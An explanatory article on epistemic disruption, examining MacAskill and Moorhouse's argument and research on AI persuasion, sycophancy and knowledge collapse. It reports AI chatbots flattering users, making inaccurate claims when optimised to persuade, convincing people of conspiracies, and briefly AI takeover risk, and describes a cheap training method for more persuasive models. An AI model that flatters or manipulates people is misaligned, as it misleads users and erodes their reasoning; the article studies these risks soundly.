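# Epistemic disruption as a grand challenge of the intelligence explosion

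## What MacAskill and Moorhouse argue

Epistemic disruption is the large effect, good or bad, that advanced AI could have on how people reason, individually and as societies. The term comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. MacAskill is a philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement. He and Moorhouse both work at Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies how the world might handle the arrival of AI far more capable than people.

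MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the outcome of an intelligence explosion depends on more than alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They reject what they call an "all or nothing" view, in which humanity loses control for good if alignment fails, and AI solves whatever problems remain if it succeeds. Their paper discusses about ten other developments that could determine how well the future goes, from new weapons to the ownership of resources in space. Epistemic disruption takes up only about three pages, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to affect how well people handle most of the others.

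### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI takes over much of the work of research and technology advances many times faster than before. They expect one because the research effort that AI could supply is growing much faster than human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year. They estimated in 2025 that the effort AI could supply was growing at least 25-fold a year, because computing power for running models was growing about 2.5-fold and each unit of it could do about ten times as much work as the year before. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes only a small share. Once AI matches the combined output of human researchers, which they think likely within two decades, its contribution would soon far exceed the human one.

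They then estimate that fitting a century of progress, at the old rate, into a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. The increase must be more than tenfold because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. Their conservative scenario assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that AI does not set off a self-sustaining cycle of improvement in its own software. Even then, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

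To show what that would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

Faster technological progress is a problem because people don't speed up with it. If everything sped up together, the same people would make the same decisions in the same order. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a second version of their thought experiment, in which the century takes its full hundred years but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of a normal waking day. Inventions arrive on schedule, but people have hardly any time to think about them. Institutions lag in the same way. The paper's example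 is the approval of Covid vaccines in the United States, where a key meeting of regulators took place almost a month after the Pfizer-BioNTech trial results came out.

Evidence published since the paper appeared gives the premise some support, but points to far less than a tenfold acceleration. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. Ben Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). However,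 The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

### What counts as a grand challenge

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the name "grand challenge" to the developments that matter most, and a footnote in the full version of the paper makes the term exact. A development is a grand challenge if decisions about how to handle it change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. Two outcomes fix the scale on which they measure that percentage. At the bottom is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. At the top is a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly morally motivated and works together to produce the best outcome. Written out, the condition is

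$$\frac{|EV_{\text{handled well}} - EV_{\text{handled badly}}|}{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{extinction}}} \geq 0.001$$

where the probabilities are those that an idealised observer would hold, on the evidence, at the time of the challenge.

This bar is low. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose extinction is worth 0 and the ideal civilisation is worth 1,000. Suppose also that the future is worth 0 if AI seizes control and 500 on average otherwise. A choice that changes the chance of a seizure by 0.2 percentage points then changes expected value by 1, which is exactly a thousandth of the difference between extinction and the ideal.

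MacAskill and Moorhouse chose the 0.1% threshold deliberately. The more familiar concept of existential risk, which they take from the philosopher Toby Ord, covers only threats to destroy humanity's long-term potential. They also want to count partial losses, such as a totalitarian regime that permanently holds 1% of all resources, and cases where recovery is possible but very unlikely. Even someone who values only the next few decades can use the definition by applying it to those decades. Because the definition only sets a threshold, it does not rank the challenges that meet it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give no figure for epistemic disruption, and a reader could accept that it meets the 0.1% threshold while thinking it much less important than a war fought with new weapons.

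### Four ways reasoning could get worse

The first harm MacAskill and Moorhouse list is super-persuasion, meaning AI that can argue for any claim, true or false, at least as well as the most skilled human advocates. Their reasoning is partly economic. Governments and others spend perhaps ten billion dollars a year on propaganda, and advertisers spend hundreds of billions on digital advertising, where they can quickly see what worked and adjust. Skilled advocacy is expensive today, which limits how many falsehoods are argued well. Once AI can write fluent arguments aimed at narrow audiences, anyone can have the equivalent of an army of lawyers, lobbyists and marketers, and people with weak defences may come to believe more falsehoods.

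The evidence they cite for this in 2025 was modest. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had found that persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of a model's size, so each tenfold increase in size added about the same small gain. The leading models wrote text only marginally more persuasive than the human-written text in the experiment. That trend alone would not produce irresistible arguments. The worry depends more on how cheaply models can produce persuasive text and how well they can target it, or on a later training method that breaks the pattern.

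People might become more resistant to persuasion once they realise that AI can argue well for anything, because it would then be sensible to give good arguments less weight. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to the effect of deepfakes, which are realistic images and recordings made by AI. Now that people know fakes are possible, they can choose to doubt pictures from sources they don't recognise. Fast-moving events would add to the difficulty, because decision-makers would have to choose between conflicting pieces of AI advice on matters they have had no time to learn about, even if much of the advice was sound. People are also hard to persuade to begin with, and often keep their ethical and political beliefs even when they cannot answer the argument against them.

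Super-persuasion makes people accept claims they should reject, while stubbornness makes them reject claims they should accept. Teaching everyone to distrust AI would therefore reduce the first harm and worsen the second. A society needs people to accept true claims more readily than false ones, and a general rise or fall in trust does not achieve this. Someone who believes nine in ten AI-written claims, regardless of whether they are true, is no better at telling true from false than someone who believes one in ten.

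MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI persuasion could do damage without changing anyone's mind, by making people unwilling to listen to AI that is right. One person could also suffer both harms at once, persuasion and unwillingness to listen. In *Project ideas*, an earlier list of proposals for improving reasoning with AI, Lukas Finnveden imagines people who ask a personal AI assistant to shield them from views they find reprehensible. Some of those views may be correct, and these people would have given the assistant control over what they hear while closing themselves to everyone else.

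Viral ideologies are bundles of ideas and values that spread widely despite being wrong or harmful. The paper's examples are the myth that Jews murdered Christians for their blood, which lasted for centuries, and the belief in witches that led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe. Some ideologies protect themselves by teaching believers to ignore or reinterpret evidence against them. In the past, people with badly false beliefs about practical matters tended to do worse, which limited how far such beliefs spread. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this limit to weaken as human survival and success come to depend less on what humans believe. Finnveden makes the same point about influence, since people who can leave every decision to AI can hold power without understanding anything. He is unsure how much this limit ever mattered, but finds it hard to rule out that it did. Someone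 could also use AI to search deliberately for ideas that spread, and do so faster than a society can correct its errors.

The fourth and last harm is a failure to take up new truths. A crucial consideration is an idea that, if taken seriously, would overturn existing plans. Heliocentrism and the theory of evolution upset the social order of their time, and a century of intellectual progress in a decade might produce several ideas as important. Some might concern subjects that MacAskill and Moorhouse think are poorly understood, such as consciousness or the ethics of creating new people. Adopting such ideas could be destabilising, but they think the greater danger is that nobody will, because institutions are slow, because some people profit from the old methods, or because people stubbornly resist AI persuasion. The second harm therefore worsens the fourth, since if AI systems do most of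 the research, a public that has learned to discount AI claims will discount the discoveries too.

### Three ways it could improve

The benefits MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for come from the same abilities. AI could check facts and arguments. Human fact-checkers have had little influence, partly because people can keep a political view after someone has corrected the individual claims behind it, and partly because few people use or trust fact-checking organisations. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more encouraged by community notes, the system on Twitter (now X) that attaches reader-written context to a post when people who usually disagree rate it helpful. They suggest that it works better than earlier attempts largely because the context appears quickly and readers don't have to look for it. AI could write such context faster. It could also point out manipulation, including by other AI systems,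 and keep discussing a hard question long after a human opponent would have lost patience. In one experiment they cite, by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, short conversations with the language model GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted for a couple of months.

Automated forecasting matters to the argument mainly as a way for AI systems to earn trust. Most advice is hard to grade, but forecasts can be checked against what happens. An AI system that made thousands of forecasts would build a public record that people could use to decide how far to rely on it. When the paper came out, expert human forecasters still did better than the best language models, so this was a prediction about later systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that trust earned on checkable questions might carry over to questions that nobody can check.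 This step is uncertain, because success in predicting elections is weak evidence of good judgement about ethics.

Their third benefit is what they call augmented and automated wisdom. They mean AI that anticipates the effects of a policy before a government adopts it, or that reasons about philosophy and long-range strategy at least as well as people do. That strategy includes how to manage an intelligence explosion, the subject of their paper.

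MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a reason to expect AI systems to be suited to all this. In an open and competitive market, they argue, users will prefer honest, truthful and reliable models, so competition will push developers to make them. They present the preference as an assumption. The argument works only if users want honesty and can recognise it. Research on flattering chatbots, which belongs to the discussion of how AI changes beliefs, is relevant to both conditions.

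Weighing the two lists, MacAskill and Moorhouse write that the effects will be mixed but that "AI's impact on reasoning will likely be positive overall". They do not explain how they reached that conclusion, and critics on both sides dispute it. One of the harms, stubbornness against persuasion, would also limit the benefits, because the helpful tools cannot do much good until people adopt and trust them, and people who resist persuasion this way lack that trust.

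MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear, separately from the four harms, in a later passage on how superintelligent advisers might differ in character. An adviser could be sycophantic and confirm what the user already thought, or disagreeable and push the user to reconsider. They treat this as a design choice that developers can make early, in a model specification, the document that sets out how a model should behave.

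Sycophancy fits none of the four descriptions well. A sycophantic AI can return the user's own opinion with better arguments attached, without anyone pushing a falsehood or the user resisting anything. Sycophancy also casts doubt on the claim about competition. In the same part of the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that government officials could already get better advice from impartial experts, but choose advisers to a significant degree for personal acquaintance, loyalty and ideological conformity. If powerful people choose human advisers this way, they may not choose honest AI advisers either.

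### Why not leave it to superintelligence

A sceptic could accept all of this and still see no reason to act now. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence (AI far smarter than people) would take over, so the state of public debate would no longer matter, while an aligned one could repair public debate along with everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with this reasoning for some problems. They would not put much effort into searching for drugs by hand if AI is about to do it far better, and they see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology.

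Epistemic disruption is different, they argue, because AI might become able to interfere with a society's reasoning, or greatly improve it, before anyone can use AI to govern the interference competently. They present this as a possibility and don't defend it at length, but Finnveden gives a reason to believe it. In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay on Forethought's website, he notes that it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true. Developers improve fastest at what they can measure. By that logic, AI should get good at persuasion before there are good tools for keeping persuasion honest, unless people make a special effort to develop those tools.

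People's delay in using good AI advice widens the gap. Procurement rules or worries about confidential data may keep it from the people who need it for some time. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that in 2025, American and British civil servants working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the best public models. Others will have access but distrust the advice, or follow only the parts they find appealing. Familiarity and trust take time to build, and a few months' head start matters a lot when a decade's change happens in a year.

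Finnveden adds that some opportunities disappear once the answers are known. People may agree to use an AI method to settle questions while each side still expects it to support its own beliefs. After the results are in, the losing side has a reason to deny that the method works. Bad reasoning can also perpetuate itself, since people who reason poorly have trouble telling which methods would help them reason better.

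The second argument for acting early is that better reasoning would help with most of the other grand challenges. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect success and failure to be correlated across these challenges, because leaders who understand their situation are less likely to make a bad decision about weapons or the treatment of digital minds through ignorance or manipulation. Better judgement would also help with problems that no one has thought of yet, which a targeted plan cannot cover.

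Finnveden had roughly estimated this benefit for one challenge, the risk that AI systems seize control. He thinks most of that risk comes from "unforced errors". Almost no one powerful wants an AI takeover, but he thinks many powerful people underestimate the chance of one. If he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the danger, his probability of takeover would "more than halve". (A person is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.) If the starting probability were 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, halving it would remove five percentage points. On the scale used to define a grand challenge, with the earlier values of 0 for a takeover and 500 for a future without one, that is a gain of 25 points out of 1,000, or 25 times the threshold.

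This is one researcher's judgement about a hypothetical in which everyone is well calibrated, which no tool will achieve. The judgement also assumes that people who see the danger can avoid it. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe races in which cautious companies and countries lower their standards to keep up with reckless ones. A company in such a race might estimate the risk correctly and still carry on because it expects a rival to build the dangerous system anyway. The more takeover risk comes from these races, the less it can be reduced by accurate beliefs alone. The rivals would also need an agreement that each could trust the other to keep.

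## Views that the danger is greater or smaller

Finnveden's estimate suggests how much accurate beliefs would be worth, but not whether people could still form them during an intelligence explosion. *Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse*, a blog post responding to MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives reasons to doubt that people could. Its author accepts the four harms but thinks MacAskill and Moorhouse greatly underestimate how destabilising these would be. The author takes "disruption" to mean turbulence that a society can manage, and expects the worse outcome of epistemic collapse, a breakdown of any shared way of deciding what is true.

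### When people no longer agree on what counts as evidence

According to the collapse argument, each remedy MacAskill and Moorhouse propose depends on something an intelligence explosion could destroy. Community notes work because people who disagree about a post still mostly agree on what counts as evidence. If AI research overturned basic beliefs about causality or consciousness every few months, that agreement might disappear, and fact-checkers would have no shared standard to appeal to. The author thinks automated forecasting has better prospects, but building a track record takes time, which people would be short of. Wise AI advice helps only those who can distinguish it from manipulation. The author expects some people to believe everything AI tells them, others to reject all of it, and most to swing between the two.

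New technologies could make this worse. AI might imitate a dead parent's voice and memories well enough to phone a grieving daughter with advice. It might predict people's choices so accurately that they doubt their own account of what they want. Some people might enhance their minds to keep up, and those who refused would live in a world run by people they couldn't understand.

The author has since called much of the post's language "overly dramatic". In a note at the top, the author now gives a 70% chance of epistemic collapse during an intelligence explosion, but only a 30% chance that the post's specific claims are true. These figures are consistent, since collapse could happen in ways the post doesn't describe, but at least 40 of the 70 percentage points must come from cases in which the post's claims are false. The post gives little support for that part of the estimate. In March 2026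 the author added that society would probably avoid collapse if it managed to implement a set of tools that Forethought had proposed, which the author called a big "if".

A reader who replied to the post doubts that such discoveries would matter much to most people, since philosophers already disagree about causality and consciousness, and nobody needs to settle those questions to follow American politics. The reader adds that people tend to get things right when mistakes have serious consequences, such as which side of the road to drive on, and keep their strangest beliefs for subjects like the age of the Earth. This second point is less reassuring in an intelligence explosion, because MacAskill and Moorhouse expect success to depend less on what people believe. The first point is stronger, because a shocking result in physics does not stop two people from agreeing on whether a minister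 gave a speech. Convincing forgeries might, so they are a more likely route to collapse than radical discoveries.

### Why small differences could grow

In April 2026, Forethought itself published a less confident forecast than MacAskill and Moorhouse's. Its essay *The good, the bad and the ugly* concludes that AI's effect on reasoning "could go either way". It separates deliberate interference, such as propaganda and surveillance, from unintended damage, which could come from a flood of plausible but wrong text or from a world that changes too fast to follow.

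The essay gives little weight to adding up benefits and harms, on the view that whichever gets ahead early will probably keep growing. Finnveden's point that bad reasoning perpetuates itself also applies to good reasoning, because people with good tools are better at recognising good new ones. Forethought's historical examples are the Scientific Revolution, in which good methods led to better ones, and cults that require members to cut off sceptical relatives. With AI, errors can also pass from one generation of models to the next, because developers train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote. Early AI systems also influence what users expect, which affects what kinds of AI they will pay for later.

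Two things limited such loops in earlier societies. First, distorting what a whole population believes took many willing helpers, and the worse the distortion became, the fewer people would help. AI could do that work instead. Second, people adapted to new forms of deception by trusting less and finding other ways to check. Forethought thinks they will keep adapting at human speed, but that AI will make the things they must adapt to change much faster. Some limits would remain, since people are not infinitely suggestible and can compare what they hear with the physical world or with what people in other countries say. However, people who get nearly all their information through AI might do so less often.

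Fast feedback loops do not have to favour deception. In one of Forethought's sketches, people start using tools that trace where a claim came from, and politicians respond with subtler language. The tools still do more good than harm because a claim's origin is hard to fake. Forethought tentatively suspects that runaway change is more likely in the bad direction than in the good one. It doesn't estimate whether any of these loops is strong enough to run away rather than die out, so its essay supports acting early better than it supports a forecast.

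### How good advice could erode shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) works out where that boundary lies for one such loop. It describes a society that could lose its general knowledge even though its AI gives accurate advice and nobody is trying to deceive anyone.

In their model, a good decision requires two kinds of knowledge. An investor has to know how shares and bonds work, which is general knowledge, and also how much risk they can personally bear, which is specific to them. The model treats each as a quantity that the person must estimate to within a fixed distance of the truth. Let $X$ be the precision of society's general knowledge (one divided by the variance of the error), $Y$ the precision of what a person knows about their own case, and $G$ the probability that an estimate of a given precision is close enough. Each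 person chooses how much effort $e$ to put into learning so as to maximise

$$\Delta_G\,G(X)+\Delta_X\,G(X)\,G(Y)-\frac{e^{\alpha}}{\alpha}, \qquad Y=\sigma^{-2}+\lambda_I e+\tau_A$$

Here $\Delta_G$ is the value of general knowledge alone, and $\Delta_X$ is the extra value of having both kinds. The last term of the first expression is the burden of effort, and $\alpha > 1$ sets how steeply it rises. A person's knowledge of their own case comes from what they knew at the start ($\sigma^{-2}$), what they learn through effort ($\lambda_I e$) and the AI's advice (with accuracy $\tau_A$).

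People who already have accurate AI advice study their own case less, because each improvement in $Y$ is worth less than the one before. General knowledge has the opposite effect, since $G(X)$ multiplies the benefit of $Y$ and so makes study more rewarding.

People who study their own problems also add a little to what everyone knows. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug gets a working program, and a public note about the fix helps thousands of strangers. The programmer gains almost nothing from the note, so its value to others doesn't affect how hard they work. Over time, general knowledge follows

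$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}}=\frac{1}{X_t+\lambda_G I e_t}+\Sigma^2$$

where $I$ is the number of people who pool what they learn, $\lambda_G$ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces, and $\Sigma^2$ measures how far the world changes from one period to the next. To take invented numbers, suppose that $X$ is 5 and $\Sigma^2$ is 0.1. If nobody learns anything, $X$ falls to about 3.3 in the next period. To keep it at 5, people's combined learning has to add another 5.

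Whether knowledge collapses depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. Acemoglu and his co-authors measure this by the elasticity $\varepsilon = 1/(\alpha-1)$, which has a critical value of 4. At that value, halving the reward reduces effort to a sixteenth. When the stock of knowledge, $X$, is close to zero, the effort needed to replace outdated knowledge is proportional to $X^2$, while the effort people make is proportional to $X^{\varepsilon/2}$. If $\varepsilon$ is above 4, the effort people make shrinks faster than the effort needed, and the remaining knowledge is lost.

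Below an elasticity of 4, better AI advice reduces general knowledge but does not eliminate it in a society that starts with some, although the level approaches zero as the advice becomes perfect. Above 4, a society keeps a high level of general knowledge only if it starts above a tipping point, and otherwise ends with none. More accurate advice raises the tipping point, and beyond a critical accuracy every society ends with no general knowledge. The personal advice is then useless too, because the model assumes that specific knowledge has no value without general knowledge.

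Modestly accurate advice can still leave people better off, since they gain more from it than they lose in shared knowledge. Acemoglu and his co-authors show that, in very large communities, the best accuracy approaches $1/\alpha$ of the critical accuracy. Collapse is possible only if $\alpha$ is below 1.25, which puts the best accuracy above 80% of the critical accuracy and leaves a regulator little room for error. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes the policy the model implies, which is a temporary ban on such advice to rebuild general knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. A cap would also weaken the advice that MacAskill and Moorhouse hope will help leaders through an intelligence explosion.

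The collapse result depends heavily on the assumption that AI advises people about their own cases but adds nothing to general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI produce general knowledge, any positive amount prevents total collapse, though more accurate advice still lowers the level of general knowledge. They expect AI to produce it where a machine can check the answers, as in games, the search for algorithms and formal proofs. AI can also help people pool what they know. In the model, this always helps, but general knowledge still dwindles as advice improves unless pooling improves quickly enough too.

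In an intelligence explosion, AI would do most of the research, so the simplest version of the model fits science and mathematics badly. It fits better for questions whose answers nobody can check quickly, such as how to run a ministry or whether to sign a treaty. Faster change would also make knowledge go out of date sooner. In the second equation, $X$ can never exceed $1/\Sigma^2$, so the most that people can know about the world falls as the world changes faster.

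Some evidence fits the assumption that AI advice reduces effort. Acemoglu and his co-authors cite studies that found less activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow, and on Wikipedia in the areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that individuals who have used AI give up sooner and do worse without it. But effort falls at any elasticity in the model, so these findings don't show whether a society is losing some knowledge or heading for collapse.

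In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) expect three mechanisms to damage collective epistemics, the ways in which a society works out what is true and whom to trust: reliance on AI for mental work, persuasion and manipulation (including sycophancy), and feedback loops that narrow the range of ideas people and AI systems draw on. They think the three are likely to amplify one another. The paper's thirty authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Costello, Pennycook and Rand, whose experiment on conspiracy theories gave MacAskill and Moorhouse one of their reasons for hope. The group agrees that AI could improve reasoning more than any earlier technology, but writes that this "will not happen by default". MacAskill and Moorhouse are more optimistic about the default because they expect competition to favour honest models.

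### The case that people are hard to fool

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also cites two sceptics, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier and the philosopher Dan Williams, who think that fears about misinformation rest on a mistaken view of how people form beliefs. Williams summarised the case when Moorhouse interviewed him for *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea.

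Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday* argues that people evolved to be wary of what others tell them, because believing a liar has always been dangerous. They reject claims that don't fit what they already think unless they find the argument convincing or trust the source. When deciding whether to trust a source, they consider whether it is likely to know and whether its interests match their own. Williams says, for example, that he trusts his mother in almost everything, but not when they are playing poker. People also trust a source less after learning that it passed on a fake.

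On the view that the danger is smaller, AI makes misinformation easier to produce, but misinformation was never scarce. The internet already has more climate denial and election denial than anyone could read. Propagandists are short of attention and of a reputation that makes people listen, and fluent AI-written text provides neither. Williams says that outright fake news is a small part of what people see online and mostly reaches people who already agree with it.

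Williams thinks many bad beliefs persist because people want them. They look for arguments that justify what they already believe or win approval from their group, and others compete to supply those arguments. Williams (2025) applied similar reasoning to social media in *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy*, arguing that it did more to reveal popular beliefs the old media had kept out of view than to manipulate people.

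By 2026 Williams had become hopeful about chatbots. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, an essay by Williams calls them "a kind of anti-social media" because they push people back towards expert opinion. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) identifies the essay as "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion". Williams builds on Matthews's observation in *Pro-social media* that the leading models give similar answers because developers train them on similar text. The models often stick to those answers even when users don't want to hear them. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) concludes more modestly that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, because most people follow little political news and lasting changes in public opinion are hard to bring about.

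Yang and her colleagues worry about the convergence in answers that Matthews and Williams welcome. Similar answers help when expert opinion is right and most people are wrong, but do harm when the experts are wrong. A period of rapid discovery would probably expose many expert errors, and a public that had learned to defer to the consensus in a model's training data might then be slow to accept a crucial consideration.

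Two papers cast doubt on how well wariness protects people against chatbots. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, suggests that in making chatbots useful, developers may have given them traits that bypass this wariness. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, show that chatbots can spread conspiracy theories as well as weaken belief in them. The sceptics' own account is also worrying, because if people want arguments for what they already believe, AI can write better ones for each of them without fooling anyone.

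### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement about whether AI can shift beliefs at scale is about timing. Williams told Hear This Idea that the sceptical case covers AI roughly like today's, only better, and declined to predict what superintelligence would do. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a philosophy paper about the later period, argues that AI will become far more persuasive than any human within our lifetimes and may not be reliably truthful. Someone could accept both views and expect little harm until AI research speeds up, and a great deal afterwards. Short experiments in which people agree to talk to a chatbot cannot settle the matter, because the sceptics' main point is that propagandists struggle to get attention and trust in ordinary life.

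The views also differ on whether people prefer honest advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that users do, but in the collapse argument, most are expected to choose comfort and a coherent story. *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025) is speculative fiction about the second possibility, in which each political camp has its own AI by 2028. The most accurate system is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and only some academics and hedge funds use it. It wins its bets against the others at first, but they learn to match it on precise questions about the near future and move their disagreements to questions that nobody can test. If that happened, a record of good forecasts would not earn an AI system trust on ethics or long-term strategy, where MacAskill and Moorhouse most hope it will.

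Even if people want honest advice, they may not learn to trust good tools in time. The wariness that protects people from AI propaganda also delays their trust in AI fact-checkers that deserve it, so the sceptics' case is less reassuring than it seems. Williams thinks people already reject reliable sources more often than they believe unreliable ones.

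## How AI changes what people believe

Researchers can test part of this disagreement by recording people's opinions before and after they talk to a chatbot. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with nearly 77,000 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on one of 707 political issues, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They also used another AI model to grade the accuracy of 466,769 of the chatbots' claims. Its grades largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers.

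### What makes a chatbot persuasive

On average, a conversation moved participants 9.4 percentage points towards the chatbot's side, or 15.2 points if they had disagreed at the start. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would raise these figures to 15.9 and 26.5.

Model size had little effect on persuasiveness. A tenfold increase would add about 1.6 points, much like the weak trend that MacAskill and Moorhouse cited for written messages. Post-training, which shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of text, mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also post-trained models for persuasion. They trained one model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would persuade people, had a chatbot draft at least a dozen replies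 at each turn, and sent the one with the highest predicted score. This made a small model that anyone can download at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions by up to 27%.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, so there is less reason to fear that AI will persuade people by exploiting what it knows about them. But the training method is cheap, which makes it more plausible that small groups will use it to build persuasive models without the large developers' safeguards.

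The most effective instructions told the model to use plenty of facts and evidence. The number of checkable claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness between the experimental conditions. Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to argue from facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16%. A participant would therefore read six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

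The inaccurate claims were probably not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model pushed to supply more facts may run out of reliable ones. If so, a propagandist gains nothing by telling a chatbot to lie, but also has little reason to check what it says.

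### AI against expert persuaders

MacAskill and Moorhouse define super-persuasion by comparison with the most skilled human advocates. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers did worse than the debaters. After practising against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters tried again and were still about four points behind.

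The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write at a human speed and length. Unrestricted models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Restricted models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants couldn't tell who was misleading them, since their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. This counts against Mercier's view that people are good at judging what others tell them.

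On ten questions of British policy, AI already argues better in text than the best people the researchers could find, but most of the effect fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

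A campaign's effect on people may only need to last until they act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked people to sign real petitions, which required a name and email address. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The methods that changed opinions the most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause. A chatbot could therefore help a movement by getting its supporters to act, even if it changes few minds.

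### Persuasion in ordinary life

These experiments assign people to conversations at random, so they can show that the conversation caused the change, but not how many people would have such a conversation without payment or what happens when a rival campaign replies. In the contest with human experts, half the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more, which is a long time to discuss policy with a stranger. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the sceptics' point about attention more generally, arguing that total influence also depends on how many people a message reaches.

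The likely cost of reaching voters supports the sceptics. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that a campaign using chatbots would spend $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 by conventional methods. In the $74 estimate, a conversation costs $3.68, of which only about five cents pays for running the model. Nearly all the rest pays for advertising to get voters to start talking, so cheaper AI would hardly reduce the total. The estimates also assume that voters who respond to an advertisement are as easy to persuade as paid participants. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the researchers found conventional campaigning is still easier to scale up.

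Experiments during real elections found smaller effects than the British policy experiments. Before the 2024 American presidential election, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of video advertisements in earlier elections. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* reports that Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump. It also reports larger effects in Canada and Poland. These participants had also agreed to take part in research, and the researchers recorded preferences rather than votes.

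Campaigns and voters used AI more in the American midterm elections of November 2026, but there was no comparable measurement of its effect. Campaigns tried AI text messaging, sometimes to persuade voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes people who asked AI to research their ballots and even to choose candidates. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong. In a Pew Research Center survey earlier that year, about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and 42% of those users searched for information with them.

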